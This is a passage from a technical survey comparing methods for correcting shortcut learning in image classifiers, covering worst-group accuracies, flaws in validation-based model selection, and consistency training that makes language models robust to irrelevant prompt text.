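Delzer and Bender corrected the same biased ResNet-18 networks with five methods. Apart from the follicles, each dataset had only 800 training and 200 validation images. The first row of the table uses the tissue images with both classes skewed towards one hospital. In the second, one class was skewed and the other was split evenly. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, with correct group labels for every method that needs them:

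| Shortcut | Standard | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue colour, both classes skewed | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Tissue colour, one class skewed | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A different method performs best in each row. The two methods that use a direction helped every time, so a shortcut that has no region can still be corrected. CFKD did worse than no correction when only one class was skewed, but it had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets.

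Some of these differences come from the setup. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods could use. DFR normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse training images that the network had often memorised. The follicle test set has only about 150 images, so its worst-group figures are rough.

The choice of settings probably distorted the results even more. Except for the follicles, each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With two rare groups, a model that guesses on those images gets all four right about 6% of the time. A search over 100 such models, if independent, would include about six that look perfect on them.

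The errors were large enough to change rankings. On a synthetic task with background brightness as the shortcut, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy was 79.6% with the correct group labels and 86.8% with labels that Delzer and Bender assigned by picking out clusters of similar heat maps by eye, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. On the follicles, the P-ClArC model chosen using the validation images scored 76.6% on the test images. A model with the same settings except for how the direction was computed would have scored 81.1%.

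Masked training faces the same difficulty, because it also requires choosing κ and the weights of the loss terms. A mask specifies which regions the model should ignore during training, but choosing between two trained models still requires images on which the shortcut fails.

### Irrelevant text in prompts

Language models have a similar problem when irrelevant words in a prompt change the answer. For example, a user might mention a mistaken belief before asking a factual question, or put a harmful request inside a fictional story. Irpan and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini models to respond the same way with and without such text, an approach called consistency training.

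The model first answers a clean prompt, without the irrelevant text. One version then trains it to give the same answer when that text is added. Another trains its internal activations to match across the two prompts. The added text corresponds to the masked region, and the model's answer to the clean prompt replaces the label, so a wrong answer to that prompt becomes the target.

Both versions made the model less susceptible to irrelevant text. They train on prompt pairs prepared in advance, so they cover a fixed set of changes and don't search for the worst one. The text version of R4 is closer to worst-case training because it searches a list of words for the swap that produces the largest gradient.

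A user can also tell some models in the prompt which part of an image to ignore. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, to ignore the background in the bird pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6% with the instruction and significantly lower without it. This approach needs no mask or training, but AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was more than 20 points higher.

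### Comparisons with PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex

None of these image studies directly compares its results with masked worst-case training. Setpal and Liu, Roder and Schweighofer, Chen and colleagues, and Delzer and Bender all leave PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex out of their baselines. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this as a general problem, since researchers often develop such methods in isolation and under different names.

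Several of the studies use Group DRO, but it can't serve as a common baseline for comparing them. Heo and colleagues used it on digits, leaves and skin lesions, and Roder and Schweighofer used it on birds, dogs and vehicles. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut. Its results depend heavily on how many training examples break the shortcut, as the results on bird images show.

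The waterbird images would suit a direct test because they come with exact masks and the new methods already have results on them. PGD-Ex would have to search with a large κ over most of each image, which is hard. IBP-Ex would probably be impractical with ResNet-50, the network used by Setpal and Liu and also by Roder and Schweighofer, because its bounds become too loose in networks of that size.
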